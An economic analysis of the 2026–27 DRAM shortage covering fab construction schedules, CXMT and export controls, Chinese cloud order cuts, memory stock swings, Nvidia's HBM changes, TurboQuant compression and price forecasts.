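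The evidence points to a real shortage of capacity in 2026, made worse by memory makers who had good reasons to expand cautiously. There is little evidence that they are leaving machines idle or hiding chips. The evidence cannot rule out an illegal agreement to limit investment, because three companies that each feared another glut would behave much as they would if they had agreed to prevent one, and laptop prices would be the same either way.

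Internal documents could settle the matter. If the suit continues, the makers may for the first time have to give the buyers' lawyers their messages about HBM allocation and cuts to ordinary DRAM, according to TrendForce. The makers' formal answers to the complaint are due on 7 December 2026, and the first case management conference is on 12 January 2027.

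## Construction schedules and when new capacity can arrive

If a memory maker had started building a new factory when prices began rising sharply in autumn 2025, buyers would have seen little of its output before late 2028. TechInsights estimates that a new factory takes three to five years from groundbreaking to meaningful output, or longer if permits or machines cause delays. An extension to an existing site can produce its first wafers in a little over two years.

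### From empty site to full output

Sites differ so much that individual projects are a better guide than an average. The best documented is the first fab in SK hynix's new cluster at Yongin, South Korea, which the company is building in phases.

A memory maker needs land and permits before it can start building a factory. In September 2025, Micron had finished only the initial phases of the environmental study for its New York site. It broke ground there in January 2026 and expects the first wafers in 2030, four to five years later, not counting the time spent on land and permits.

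The site also needs power, cooling and water treatment. Micron lists energy infrastructure among the causes of slow construction, along with permits, a shortage of skilled building workers and long building times. These utilities add no delay if they are ready before the fab is. At Yongin, the first wastewater plant was more than 99 per cent complete by early November 2026 and the central utility building about 90 per cent, according to *골조 끝낸 SK하이닉스 용인 1기 팹, 내년 4분기 첫 양산…'트리니티팹'도 베일 벗었다* (이, 2026).

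The next step is to build the shell, which is the frame and outer walls. SK hynix started the second phase of the fab in April 2026. Seven months later, it had finished the foundation piles and begun raising the frame. It aims to complete this phase in June 2028, 26 months after starting.

Once a fab's frame is complete, builders fit out the cleanroom with air filters, pipes and wiring. In the first phase of SK Hynix's Yongin fab, the frame was complete by early November 2026 and the first cleanroom should open in February 2027, at least three months later. The fab has an unusual design, with three production floors stacked on top of one another (Han, 2026, *SK Hynix races to open Yongin triple-deck fab in 2027*).

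Wang (2026) reports in *SK Hynix reportedly starts ordering equipment for Yongin fab* that SK hynix began ordering machines in July 2026, seven months before the cleanroom's planned opening. The company ordered early because delivery can take more than a year in busy periods.

Installing and adjusting the machines takes most of another year. SK hynix expects to ship its first production wafers from Yongin in the fourth quarter of 2027, eight to ten months after the cleanroom opens. Its M15X fab in Cheongju could also produce its first chips eight to ten months after its cleanroom opened.

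Even then, a new fab adds little to supply at first. Micron told investors in September 2026 that new fabs typically need several quarters after first output to contribute much, according to 鲍's *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%*. During that time, engineers find out why chips fail, customers test samples, and the maker installs more machines. Yields can take months to improve, as they reportedly did with Samsung's HBM4. Carmakers take especially long to approve a new part, according to CSIS.

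If the second-phase building at Yongin is complete in June 2028, these intervals put the first production wafers eight to ten months later, roughly between February and April 2029. Another three quarters of output growth would run to around the end of 2029, about three years and eight months after construction began. SK hynix could save some time by opening part of the cleanroom early.

### Faster routes

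Makers have four quicker ways to get more DRAM, but each is limited.

A maker can avoid years of construction by adding machines to a cleanroom it already has, and M15X shows that chips can follow within a year of the cleanroom opening. But most of the existing space is full. According to 许, TrendForce's analyst said at the Goldman Sachs event in October 2026 that the shortage of cleanroom space and long waits for machines were the main limits on new DRAM capacity.

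Moving to a newer process node is already adding a lot of memory. Micron's 1-gamma node accounted for nearly half of its phone and PC revenue in the summer of 2026, and it plans to start volume production on the next node in the second half of 2027. But newer nodes need more processing steps, so each wafer requires more machines and floor space. Suppose a new node fits 30 per cent more bits on a wafer, but each wafer needs 10 per cent more machine time. A full cleanroom would then process 9 per cent fewer wafers, and its output would rise by 18 per cent instead of 30.

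Some new buildings will therefore only make up for the space that newer nodes use. Micron says its expansion in Japan is meant to support its move to newer nodes. SK hynix's finance chief, Kim Woo-hyun, said in October that it was becoming harder to raise output by making circuits finer, and that part of the company's investment was for changing its technology and making more valuable products, according to 정 and 황 (2026), in *[IR] SK하닉 "신규 팹 건설 일정 앞당겨…클린룸, 단계별 오픈*.

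A memory maker can also buy an existing factory. Micron expects meaningful shipments by mid-2027 from its Tongluo fab in Taiwan, which it still described as "newly acquired" in June 2026. The time from purchase to meaningful shipments should therefore be a little over a year. Buying the fab saved Micron the time needed to construct a building, but few suitable buildings are probably for sale at any one time.

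The last route is to convert NAND flash lines to DRAM. Samsung has closed an old flash fab at Hwaseong, moved out the equipment and begun expanding DRAM production there. Chen (2026), in *Samsung boosts Hwaseong DRAM capacity as it converts older NAND lines*, reports that general-purpose DRAM capacity should rise by about 15 per cent by the end of 2026.

That gain depends on whether the 15 per cent refers to all of Samsung or only to Hwaseong. Rißka's *DRAM-Ausbaupläne im Detail* puts the combined capacity of Samsung, SK hynix, Micron and CXMT at about 2 million DRAM wafers a month at the end of 2026. If Samsung has a third of that and uses 180,000 wafers for HBM, a 15 per cent rise in its remaining capacity would add about 73,000 wafers a month, more than the full capacity of Nanya's Fab 5A. A 15 per cent rise at Hwaseong alone would add less.

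Converting cleanroom space from flash to DRAM also worsens the flash shortage. Micron cites this lost space as one reason flash supply is growing slowly. Someone building a PC may therefore pay less for RAM but more for the solid-state drive.

### The main projects

Makers seldom announce a fab's full wafer capacity or how much of it will go to HBM, so the second column gives what is known about each project's size and products. The dates for meaningful supply are estimated by adding nine to twelve months to the date of first output, except for Tongluo's, which comes from Micron.

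| Project | Size and products | First output | Meaningful supply | Change of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix M15X | | About mid-2026 | Spring to mid-2027 | |
| Micron Tongluo | Existing fab of 300,000 square feet | | Mid-2027 | One quarter earlier |
| Micron Idaho 1 | | Mid-2027 | Spring to mid-2028 | Was second half of 2027 |
| SK hynix Yongin, phase 1 | 20,000 wafers a month at first | Q4 2027 | Second half of 2028 | Cleanroom opening moved up to February 2027 |
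| Micron Japan expansion | For newer nodes | Late 2028 | Second half of 2029 | |
| Micron Idaho 2 | | Late 2028 | Second half of 2029 | |
| SK hynix Yongin, phase 2 | 35.2 trillion won | Early 2029 (estimate) | About end of 2029 | |
| Samsung Onyang | HBM | 2029 | 2029–30 | |
| Micron New York 1 | | 2030 | Late 2030 or 2031 | |
| Samsung Pyeongtaek P5 | Machine orders worth billions of dollars | | | |

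Micron expects to be shipping useful quantities from Tongluo by mid-2027, when the first Idaho fab will only be starting to produce wafers. Micron has also begun building a second cleanroom of similar size at Tongluo, with room for the most advanced lithography machines.

Construction schedules have changed only slightly. In September 2025, Micron expected the first wafers from Idaho in the second half of 2027, and in December it moved the date to mid-2027, according to MarketBeat (2025), which is six months earlier at most. Record prices can lead a company to start building sooner, but they can do little to shorten work already under way.

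Samsung's plans are harder to date. In July, *Samsung preps multi-billion-dollar P5 orders as AI boom speeds up memory demand* (Yu, 2026) reported that the company was preparing to buy machines for P5, a new fab at its Pyeongtaek site. If P5 follows the Yongin schedule of 15 to 17 months from first orders to first production wafers, it would start production around the end of 2027. *Samsung to break ground on Onyang HBM expansion in October* (Wang, 2026) gives the 2029 date for Onyang.

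The largest announced sums are a poor guide to the next few years. In June, SK hynix said it would spend 1,100 trillion won (about $710 billion) at three Korean sites "over the coming decades" and finish the Yongin cluster 12 years sooner than planned (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*). In August, its board approved 54.3 trillion won of spending through 2031, about 5 per cent of that total. Evertiq's *SK hynix invests $38 billion in chip plants in South Korea* (2026) reports that 35.2 trillion won of this is for the second phase at Yongin and 19.1 trillion is for M17, another fab in Cheongju.

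Micron's budget is a better guide because it covers a definite period. In December 2025 the company planned to spend about $20 billion in the financial year ending in early September 2026. By June it expected to spend $27 billion. It now expects to spend about $25 billion in the first half of the next financial year and more in the second half. Over half of the increase is for construction, so much of this money will not produce chips until 2028 or later.

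### What the new capacity adds in 2027

TrendForce's analyst expected Samsung and SK hynix each to add 80,000 to 100,000 wafers a month in 2027, with most of Samsung's going to HBM. The analyst expected no effective increase in DRAM supply before 2028, although machine deliveries should start to improve in the second half of 2027.

Together the two companies would add 160,000 to 200,000 wafers a month, or 8 to 10 per cent of Rißka's total of 2 million. HBM takes about 22 per cent of wafers at the end of 2026, which leaves 1.56 million for conventional DRAM, the kind that matters to PC buyers. The next table compares the new wafers with that figure under three assumptions about HBM.

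| Use of the new wafers | Change in conventional wafers a month | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|
| All go to conventional DRAM | +160,000 to +200,000 | +10% to +13% |
| Samsung puts 70,000 into HBM, and the rest go to conventional DRAM | +90,000 to +130,000 | +6% to +8% |
| HBM rises to 30% of all wafers | −48,000 to −20,000 | −3% to −1% |

The 70,000 in the second row is the Korean newspaper estimate of Samsung's HBM growth in 2027. That row assumes all of SK hynix's new wafers go to conventional DRAM, which is optimistic because SK hynix is the largest HBM supplier. The last row uses TrendForce's forecast of HBM's share at the end of 2027 and is probably the most realistic of the three.

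The calculation leaves out expansion by Micron and CXMT. If HBM takes 30 per cent of capacity, the total has to reach about 2.23 million wafers a month for conventional DRAM to keep its 1.56 million. Micron and CXMT would need to add between 30,000 and 70,000 wafers a month to reach that total. They may well manage that with Micron's Tongluo site and CXMT's new lines, but that would only keep conventional DRAM wafer capacity level.

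The 2 million figure needs some caution because Rißka took it from a chart that an analyst at the research firm Citrini posted online. It is a theoretical maximum that doesn't subtract failed chips, and it omits the small Taiwanese makers. Still, it is consistent with the 1.8 million wafers implied by TrendForce's figures for 2024.

New capacity also produces only part of its full output in its first year. If makers install the new machines evenly through 2027 and chips take five months to make, machines that arrive in January would produce chips for seven months of the year, and machines that arrive in August would produce none. The new capacity would therefore supply only 17 per cent in 2027 of what it could make in a full year. For the two Korean companies, that would average 27,000 to 34,000 wafers a month, or less than 2 per cent of the world total.

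The 24 per cent growth in DRAM bit supply that TrendForce forecasts for 2027 must therefore come mostly from newer nodes and machines installed during 2026. If newer nodes bring smaller gains than before, as both Micron and SK hynix say, the forecast may be too high.

### Disagreement about 2027 and 2028

Samsung expects the shortage to be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and to last through 2028 (Chen 2026, *Samsung*). Micron also expects supply to be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. Both companies know their own construction plans better than anyone, but such warnings also help them sell long-term contracts.

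By contrast, Sigmaintell, a consultancy in Beijing, expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 as DRAM capacity grows and demand changes (Chiang, 2026, *Sigmaintell*). The construction dates only partly support this forecast. Of the new fabs, only M15X and Tongluo are likely to supply much memory before 2028, so most of the narrowing in 2027 would have to come from weaker demand, converted production lines or CXMT.

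Ingenic, a Beijing company that sells specialised memory, thinks capacity at contract DRAM factories is unlikely to improve before the second half of 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *Ingenic says DRAM foundry capacity strain won't ease until 2H27* (2026).

The plans for after 2028 are much larger. The chart Rißka describes shows the four biggest makers reaching 4.8 million wafers a month by the end of 2030, 2.4 times their 2026 level. The number of wafers would grow by 24 or 25 per cent a year. If each wafer also held 10 per cent more bits every year, total bits would grow by about 37 per cent a year, compared with the mid-20s percentage growth Micron estimates for 2026.

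How much of this would reach PCs depends on how many wafers go to HBM. If HBM took 30 per cent of wafers in 2030, 3.36 million would be left for conventional DRAM, a rise of 21 per cent a year. If it took half, 2.4 million would be left, a rise of 11 per cent a year.

SK hynix says customers are in effect asking for five times as much memory as it makes today, while it can at most double its output by 2030. The demand figure is hard to trust because it may include duplicate orders.

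The makers may not build everything they have planned, either. Kim said SK hynix would put up shells early but open cleanrooms in stages, adding machines and raising output according to demand. Micron similarly promises to stay "disciplined". With a shell ready, a maker can respond to new demand in perhaps a year and a half instead of four years. It can also leave the shell empty if orders weaken, which makes a repeat of the mid-1990s overbuilding less likely. The drawback for PC buyers is that a large building programme does not guarantee more chips.

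### CXMT and the American rules

The Chinese DRAM maker CXMT could add supply sooner than a new American fab. According to research described in *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims* (Shilov, 2026), its capacity is nearly level with Micron's, and China is on course to become the second-largest DRAM producer. The Bank of Korea counts Chinese expansion among the risks to the memory boom, as reported in *한은 "반도체 복합 충격 와도 내년 3%대 성장·수출 1조달러* (홍, 2026).

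Wafer capacity overstates how much memory CXMT can supply. If CXMT has about as much wafer capacity as Micron, it earns less than half as much per wafer, based on their revenue shares for the third quarter of 2026. Lower prices probably explain only part of the gap, since Rißka found that modules with CXMT chips were hardly any cheaper in shops. CXMT's wafers must also yield fewer saleable bits, or bits that are sold in less valuable products.

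CXMT's main technical limit is lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns on the wafer. Export controls keep the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, out of China, while Micron has signed a multi-year deal to get them from their Dutch maker, ASML. CXMT has to use an older type, immersion DUV, which uses light of a longer wavelength. Printing very fine lines with it requires exposing the same layer several times, so each wafer takes more machine time. Shilov says CXMT's further growth depends on the supply of these DUV machines.

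Two American measures affect CXMT. The first is the Pentagon's 1260H list of firms linked to China's military. The Pentagon briefly removed CXMT and the flash maker YMTC from the list in February 2026, then put them back without explaining why, according to CSIS. The second is section 744.23 of the US export regulations, which requires suppliers to get licences for some of what they sell CXMT and so makes production harder.

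The export rule covers what CXMT buys, and the Pentagon's list mainly makes the company a risky supplier for firms that deal with the US government. Neither measure is a general ban on importing CXMT's chips. One compromise over Apple's request to use Chinese memory would let American companies put the chips only in devices they sell in China.

Buying from CXMT would help Apple more than it would help buyers in general. Suppose CXMT makes 10 units of memory and sells them all to Chinese phone makers, while Apple buys 10 from Samsung. If Apple switches to CXMT, the Chinese phone makers have to buy from Samsung instead, and the total supply of memory doesn't change. CXMT's growth already helps American buyers indirectly, because each chip it sells in China leaves a Korean one for somebody else.

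The exchange is imperfect in practice because customers need time to approve a new supplier, and CXMT may have chips that Chinese buyers don't want. A large order from Apple could also encourage CXMT to expand. But the restrictions on chipmaking machines matter more for world supply because they limit CXMT's total output. Relaxing them would also help China make more advanced chips, which the restrictions are meant to prevent.

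### What governments could do about supply

The nine industry associations that wrote to the US Treasury and Commerce secretaries made several other requests. The next table sorts the main proposals by how soon they could help, based on the construction evidence.

| Proposal | When it could help | Effect on world DRAM supply |
|---|---|---|
| Build more fabs in the US and allied countries | Three to five years | Increase |
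| Convert other chipmakers' factories | A little over a year, if as fast as Tongluo | Increase, with fewer chips of other kinds |
| Direct more of the existing supply to consumer products | Within months | None |
| Allow more use of Chinese memory | Once customers have approved the chips | Small at first |

The associations also asked the government to look again at funding under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. More money would probably do little for now. Micron's award of just over $6 billion for Idaho and New York is about a quarter of what the company expects to spend in six months. Micron has plenty of cash but lacks finished buildings, machines and construction workers. Faster permits and better power connections would address construction delays more directly, though mainly for factories that chipmakers have not yet started building.

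Directing existing chips to consumer products is the only proposal that could lower PC memory prices quickly. In the earlier example of a 10 per cent shortage, if data centres gave up 5 of their 50 units, other buyers would pay 2.0 times the old price instead of 4.4 times. Data centre owners would then have expensive processors sitting idle for lack of memory.

The makers' objection that intervention would distort the market has some merit for price caps, which would weaken the incentive to build without increasing the supply of chips. The objection is weaker for Chinese competition, which would increase supply and reduce the three makers' profits.

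The US government would also find it hard to direct supply. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio has asked the Commerce Department to press all three makers to put American demand first, mainly to help the car industry. But two of the three are Korean, and Micron makes less than 2 per cent of its memory in the United States, a share the government hopes to raise to 10 per cent over the next decade. The makers have also already promised many of their chips to data centres under contracts that run to 2030.

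## Market reactions when AI demand looked weaker

New factories will add little memory before 2028, so prices would probably fall sooner only if demand weakened. The clearest test so far came in late 2026, when Chinese cloud companies cut their orders for 2027. DRAM contract prices kept rising afterwards, but spot prices for NAND flash fell by about a fifth.

### The Chinese order cuts

Early in the fourth quarter, some Chinese cloud companies began cutting their 2027 orders for server DRAM, except those under long-term agreements. By the middle of the quarter they were also cutting orders for enterprise SSDs, the flash drives that data centres use, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*.

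TrendForce's explanation, reported in Evertiq's *NAND flash prices set to fall in 2027 as Chinese cloud firms* (2026), is that the Chinese cloud companies could not get enough AI processors, already had large stocks, and were in a price war over tokens. The price war suggests that AI was earning them too little. The processor shortage could have reduced their memory purchases even if demand for AI was strong, because a company waiting for processors has no use for more memory.

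| | DRAM | NAND flash |
|---|---|---|
| North American response | Bought the chips that Chinese companies gave up | Ordered more, but not enough to offset the cuts |
| Contract prices, Q4 2026 (forecast) | +10–15% | +8–13%, after a downward revision |
| Contract prices in 2027 (forecast) | Smaller rises, perhaps flat in the second half | −0–5% in the first quarter, then falls for all products |
| Revenue in 2027 (forecast) | $1,153bn, up 69% | $419bn, up 29% |

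TrendForce lowered its 2027 revenue forecasts for DRAM and flash on 25 November because of the cuts, according to 凤凰网's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). The new forecasts were still well above those from May, which were $903 billion for DRAM and about $377 billion for flash.

DRAM spot prices slipped on 27 November, when the 8-gigabit DDR4 chip traded at $42.71 and the 16-gigabit DDR5 chip at $60.33, each down less than 1 per cent from the previous trading day, according to *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (권, 2026). But in October the same chips had cost $27.50 and about $52 on contract. The spot price would have to fall 36 per cent for DDR4 and 14 per cent for DDR5 to reach those levels, so contract prices can keep rising for a while as spot prices fall.

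### Why flash turned and DRAM did not

The main difference between DRAM and flash was the number of unmet orders. Suppose makers can supply 100 units of each, and at current prices buyers want 103 units of DRAM but only 101 of flash. If Chinese companies cancel 2 units of DRAM, other buyers take them and demand still exceeds supply, so there is no pressure on the price to fall. The same cut in flash orders leaves demand at 99, one unit short of supply. At an elasticity of 0.15, the price of flash has to drop 6.5 per cent to sell the last unit.

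Supply growth explains less of the split. TrendForce expects flash output to grow by 25 to 30 per cent in 2027, not much more than the 24 per cent it has forecast for DRAM. But HBM will use many of the new DRAM wafers, and no flash product takes up wafers in the same way. Flash makers can also get more from existing factories by stacking more layers of memory cells and storing four bits in each cell.

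Chinese competition is stronger in flash too. YMTC, the main Chinese flash maker, had 14 per cent of world shipments in the second quarter of 2026 and has recently become more willing to negotiate on price. TrendForce expects Chinese makers to reach nearly 19 per cent of flash output in 2027.

In July, DRAMeXchange reported that TrendForce already expected flash supply to overtake demand in 2027 as new capacity opened and consumers bought less. The Chinese cuts probably made the surplus larger and brought it forward. Prices fell quickly once the surplus was in sight. TechSpot's *NAND flash prices fell 20% in the last two weeks* (2026) reports that the whole fall happened over two weeks in November, when distributors were trying to clear their stocks.

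The North American purchases are evidence that demand for DRAM was real, because a cloud company that had ordered the same chips twice would have little reason to buy more when some became available. Such a company could still have been stockpiling. The evidence is also limited because most DRAM was already committed. According to 许, TrendForce put long-term agreements at 60 to 70 per cent of volumes, so buyers could cut only the rest.

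SK hynix says its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out until 2029, but that claim includes deals still under negotiation. Signed agreements cover a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

A backlog of unmet orders also keeps prices from falling when AI demand weakens. Each cut in AI demand uses up some of that backlog, so a second cut of the same size could lower prices much more than the first.

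### Why memory shares fell when DRAM prices did not

Memory shares dropped sharply several times in 2026, usually on news about AI spending:

| Date | News | Memory shares | DRAM prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | Google publicises TurboQuant, a way to save memory | Fell | Spot prices slipped that month, but contract prices rose by about 60% the next quarter |
| 23 June | Doubts about returns on AI spending | Micron and the flash maker SanDisk down over 13% | Contract prices rose 13–18% the next quarter |
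| 28 July | Worries about Nvidia's financing for an OpenAI project and about Chinese competition | Samsung and SK hynix down as much as 9.5% | Contract prices rose 13–18% that quarter |
| 14 September | Heads of Anthropic and OpenAI call for slower AI development | Micron and SanDisk down 6%, SK hynix 7% | The DDR5 contract price rose 4% in October |
| 13 October | CXMT advances a new chip design | Micron, Samsung and SK hynix fell | The DDR4 contract price rose 5.8% that month |
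| 20 November | Fears of an AI bubble | Samsung down 7%, SK hynix 5.9% | Spot prices slipped, but contract prices kept rising |

The June figures come from TechNews's *韓國記憶體股價暴跌，美晶片股遭拋售波動大* (2026) and the July figures from The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix slide amid Nvidia financing worries, China competition* (2026). The September figures come from Moadel's *Memory Stocks Lead AI Selloff* (2026), the October news from Hindustan Times' *Why are Micron, SK Hynix and Samsung stocks falling?* (2026), and the November figures from Choi's *Samsung, SK hynix tumble as analysts split on chip outlook* (2026).

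Only the November fall followed a known cut in memory orders. The contrast between memory prices and memory shares was sharpest in July. On July 21, DIGITIMES reported record spot prices for DDR5 modules, and Wang described the rally in memory shares as stalled.

A share price reflects the profits investors expect a company to make over many years, while a contract price reflects supply and demand in one quarter. Suppose investors expect a memory maker to earn $20 billion a year for four years and then $5 billion a year for six, a total of $110 billion. If they decide the boom will end a year sooner, the ten-year total drops to $95 billion, and the shares could fall by 14 per cent without any change in this year's orders or prices.

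Estimates of those later profits vary widely. On 20 November, Samsung closed at 183,100 won and SK hynix at 1.113 million won. According to Choi, the analyst Lee Joo-wan had valued Samsung at 70,000 won a share and SK hynix at 200,000, arguing that their profits depend more on rising prices than on rising production. Less than a month before the November fall, Goldman Sachs had confirmed price targets of 500,000 won for Samsung and 3.5 million won for SK hynix.

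Share prices can also fall for reasons other than weaker demand. In October, investors worried that CXMT would compete harder, which would help RAM buyers. Share prices may turn out to have predicted the 2028 market correctly, but in 2026 they were no guide to memory prices a few months later.

### Less memory in Nvidia's next processor

In August, the news site The Information reported that Nvidia was testing versions of Rubin Ultra, an AI processor due in the second half of 2027, with much less HBM than planned. Nvidia had announced up to 1 terabyte per processor, but some samples had 192 or 256 gigabytes, less than the 288 gigabytes in its current Vera Rubin, according to 권 (2026), in *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토*.

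Nvidia reportedly tested leaner memory designs for Rubin Ultra because it feared that makers could not produce enough HBM4E in time and was unsure how well twelve-layer stacks would work. Although the tests could look like a fall in demand from a very large HBM buyer, Li (2026), in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*, read them as a sign of a worsening shortage.

Nvidia then reportedly asked Samsung and SK hynix for more eight-layer HBM4 for Vera Rubin, to ease problems with heat, packaging and supply (Wang (2026), in *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight*). By September it was also moving Rubin Ultra towards eight layers, partly because memory costs were rising, according to Wang (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*. In late October 许 reported that Rubin Ultra would use eight-layer HBM4, with 13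 per cent less bandwidth.

Putting less HBM in each processor frees memory only if something other than HBM limits how many processors Nvidia can make. Suppose memory makers can supply 288 million gigabytes of HBM, enough for 1 million processors with 288 gigabytes each or 1.5 million with 192. If HBM is the limit, Nvidia uses the same amount either way, and the extra 500,000 processors also need conventional memory. If something else limits Nvidia to 1 million processors, its HBM needs fall by a third.

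Customers may also need more processors to hold the same model if each processor has less memory. A model with a trillion one-byte weights fits on four processors with 288 gigabytes each but needs six with 192 gigabytes each, for a total of 1,152 gigabytes either way.

Shorter stacks could still help PC buyers a little, because makers would lose fewer dies to failed bonds. If each bond succeeds 97 per cent of the time, 78 per cent of eight-layer stacks work, compared with 69 per cent of twelve-layer stacks. The same amount of HBM would then take roughly a tenth fewer DRAM wafers. However, TrendForce expects eight-layer HBM4 to cost Nvidia 5 to 10 per cent more per bit, because fewer memory dies share each base die.

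### What TurboQuant saves

Memory shares fell after a Google post on 24 March 2026 about TurboQuant, a method for compressing the KV cache, which stores intermediate results and grows with every token in a conversation. In the post, *TurboQuant*, Zandieh and Mirrokni (2026) wrote that the method shrinks the cache at least sixfold without losing accuracy. The underlying paper, *TurboQuant* (2025), was already almost a year old.

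A model typically stores each number in the cache with 16 bits. Using fewer bits saves memory but introduces rounding errors, and most methods also have to store scaling factors for each small block of numbers, which can add 1 or 2 bits per number. TurboQuant first applies a random rotation to each list of numbers. The rotated values follow a predictable pattern, so it can round them without storing separate factors for every block. It then uses one more bit per number to correct the bias that rounding would cause when the model compares tokens.

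Morgan Stanley analyst Shawn Kim said this made AI "8x faster while using 6x less memory", as quoted by The Edge Singapore. But the sixfold saving applies only to the cache, not to the model's weights. The eightfold speed-up is for a single step of the calculation, and Google measured it against 32-bit numbers.

Google's tests used fairly small models. Kurtić, Goin and Marques, in *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*, tested four models with 30 billion to more than 200 billion weights, on longer documents and harder problems. They compared TurboQuant with FP8, a simpler 8-bit format that current processors already support:

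| Cache format | Cache capacity, compared with 16-bit | Accuracy | Work done per second, compared with 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 2 times | Almost no loss | About the same |
| TurboQuant, 4-bit | Up to 3.4 times | Down 1–4 points on most tests | About 75% |
| TurboQuant, 3-bit | Up to 3.7 times | Down as much as 20 points on hard maths and coding | 66–73% |

TurboQuant helped most when a system was running out of memory. During a sudden rush of requests, the slowest users waited about 17 seconds for the first word with the 16-bit cache, under 3.5 seconds with TurboQuant, and 1.3 seconds with FP8.

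The saving for a whole system is therefore much smaller than the headline figure. Suppose a system holds 1 terabyte of weights and 3.3 terabytes of 16-bit cache, 4.3 in total. A sixfold cut in the cache would reduce the total by 64 per cent, to 1.55 terabytes. But if the owner already stores the cache in FP8, the total is 2.65 terabytes, and moving to 4-bit TurboQuant reduces it by only 26 per cent, to 1.97, and slows the system down.

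The spring dip in kit prices had begun before Google's post. Two months after the post, TrendForce raised its forecast for DRAM revenue in 2026 to $618.7 billion and expected prices to keep rising through 2027. Quartz reported that Ben Barringer, an analyst at the investment firm Quilter Cheviot, thought shareholders were mostly taking profits after a long rise.

### Could saving memory raise total use?

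Some analysts argued that TurboQuant would increase demand for memory. They cited the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal. Similarly, if AI gets cheaper to run, people may use so much more of it that total demand for memory rises. Ray Wang of SemiAnalysis told CNBC that removing a technical limit leads to more powerful models, which need better hardware.

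Whether a memory-saving method raises total memory use depends on how much it lowers the cost of each task. If memory is 40 per cent of that cost and a new method halves the memory needed, the task gets 20 per cent cheaper, other things being equal. Total memory use then rises only if people run more than twice as many tasks. That requires an elasticity of demand for AI tasks of more than 3.1, which is very high.

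The result changes if memory limits how many users the system can serve at once. If new users have to wait because the cache is full, halving the cache each user needs lets the same processors serve up to twice as many people. The cost of each task can then fall by almost half, because more tasks share the cost of the processors and the building as well as the memory. Total memory use then rises at any elasticity much above 1. The paradox is therefore more plausible for an AI service short of memory than for one with memory to spare.

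The evidence from 2025 and 2026 leans towards rising total use but can't settle the question. Data centres took about twice as much memory in 2026 as in 2024, and Micron's customers were slowing the growth of memory per server so they could ship more servers. Neither fact shows what would have happened without the savings. In a shortage, makers sell everything they produce whether or not buyers use it efficiently, so shipments are a poor test. Efficiency would affect the price instead, but other factors also moved the price in 2026.

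### What could stop AI spending from growing

The best evidence so far that weak returns on AI can reduce orders comes from China, where cloud companies cut theirs partly because they were slow to make money from AI and were undercutting each other on token prices. In North America, cloud companies raised their forecasts for 2027 again in the autumn, with projects for AI agents and general-purpose servers already under construction. The higher forecasts show confidence in future revenue, but not necessarily in profit.

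The July sell-off followed news that Nvidia might provide $250 billion of financing for an OpenAI project. A supplier that lends to its customers can keep orders high for a time, but it loses more if those customers fail. On 21 November Elon Musk warned that delays in starting up data centres could leave AI companies needing hundreds of billions of dollars in extra working capital.

Smaller AI cloud companies, often called neoclouds, are already having trouble raising money. Samsung president Kim Yong-kwan played this down at a conference in November because they make up only about 8 per cent of the market. But if they also buy 8 per cent of the memory, cutting their orders by a quarter would free 2 per cent of it, as much as the entire DRAM shortage TrendForce estimates for 2026.

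*Shortages of power or processors.* The Chinese cuts show how a lack of processors can reduce memory orders. TrendForce thinks demand in China will depend partly on whether the country relaxes its own restrictions on buying foreign processors. In the United States, major data-centre projects planned for 2028 still need approval, and TrendForce considers policy after the midterm elections important for them. A delay in approval would move memory orders to a later year without necessarily cancelling them.

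Rubin Ultra is the clearest sign that expensive memory is changing what AI companies build. Even if memory takes only 40 or 50 per cent of cloud companies' budgets in 2027, well below TrendForce's forecast, it leaves less money for processors and buildings. This constraint eases when memory prices fall, because cloud companies can then afford more memory.

AI companies could also choose to slow down. Investors took that possibility seriously in September, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development, but the higher North American forecasts came afterwards.

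### A slowdown or a crash

AI companies' spending could grow more slowly (a slowdown) or fall from one year to the next (a crash). Either could end the DRAM shortage, because supply is growing too. KB Securities, a South Korean brokerage cited by Choi, expects DRAM supply to grow by 18 per cent in 2027 and demand by 25 per cent.

Suppose makers supply 100 units in 2026 and buyers want 102 at current prices, half for data centres and half for everyone else. If demand from PC, phone and other buyers stays flat, the outcome for 2027 depends on the data centres:

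| Change in data-centre demand | Total wanted | If supply grows 18% | If supply grows 24% |
|---|---|---|---|
| +50% | 127.5 | 9.5 short | 3.5 short |
| +40% | 122.4 | 4.4 short | 1.6 surplus |
| +15% | 109.7 | 8.3 surplus | 14.3 surplus |
| −20% | 91.8 | 26.2 surplus | 32.2 surplus |

Data centres' demand for memory would have to grow by 31 per cent in 2027 to keep the market balanced under KB's supply forecast, and by 43 per cent under TrendForce's. Growth of 15 per cent would leave a surplus of 7 to 12 per cent of supply.

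Shortages of power, processors or memory are more likely to cause a slowdown than a crash, because the companies would still want to build and have the money. Weak returns or a loss of finance could cause a crash, particularly if lenders and shareholders lost confidence in several companies at once. In both cases, take-or-pay contracts would delay the effect on memory makers.

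## Forecasts and scenarios for a fall in prices

By late November 2026, most independent forecasters expected DRAM contract prices to stop rising during 2027 and fall in 2028, while manufacturers predicted a much longer shortage.

### When forecasters expect the turn

Within a month, TrendForce moved its expected end to the price rises about a year earlier. On 27 October its analyst expected prices to keep rising into the first half of 2028, 许 reported. On 18 November TrendForce forecast rises of 5 to 10 per cent in the first quarter of 2027, 3 to 8 per cent in the second, and 0 to 5 per cent in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). By 27 November it thought prices might be flat in the second half of 2027, and it expected all conventional DRAM products to get cheaper from the first quarter of 2028.

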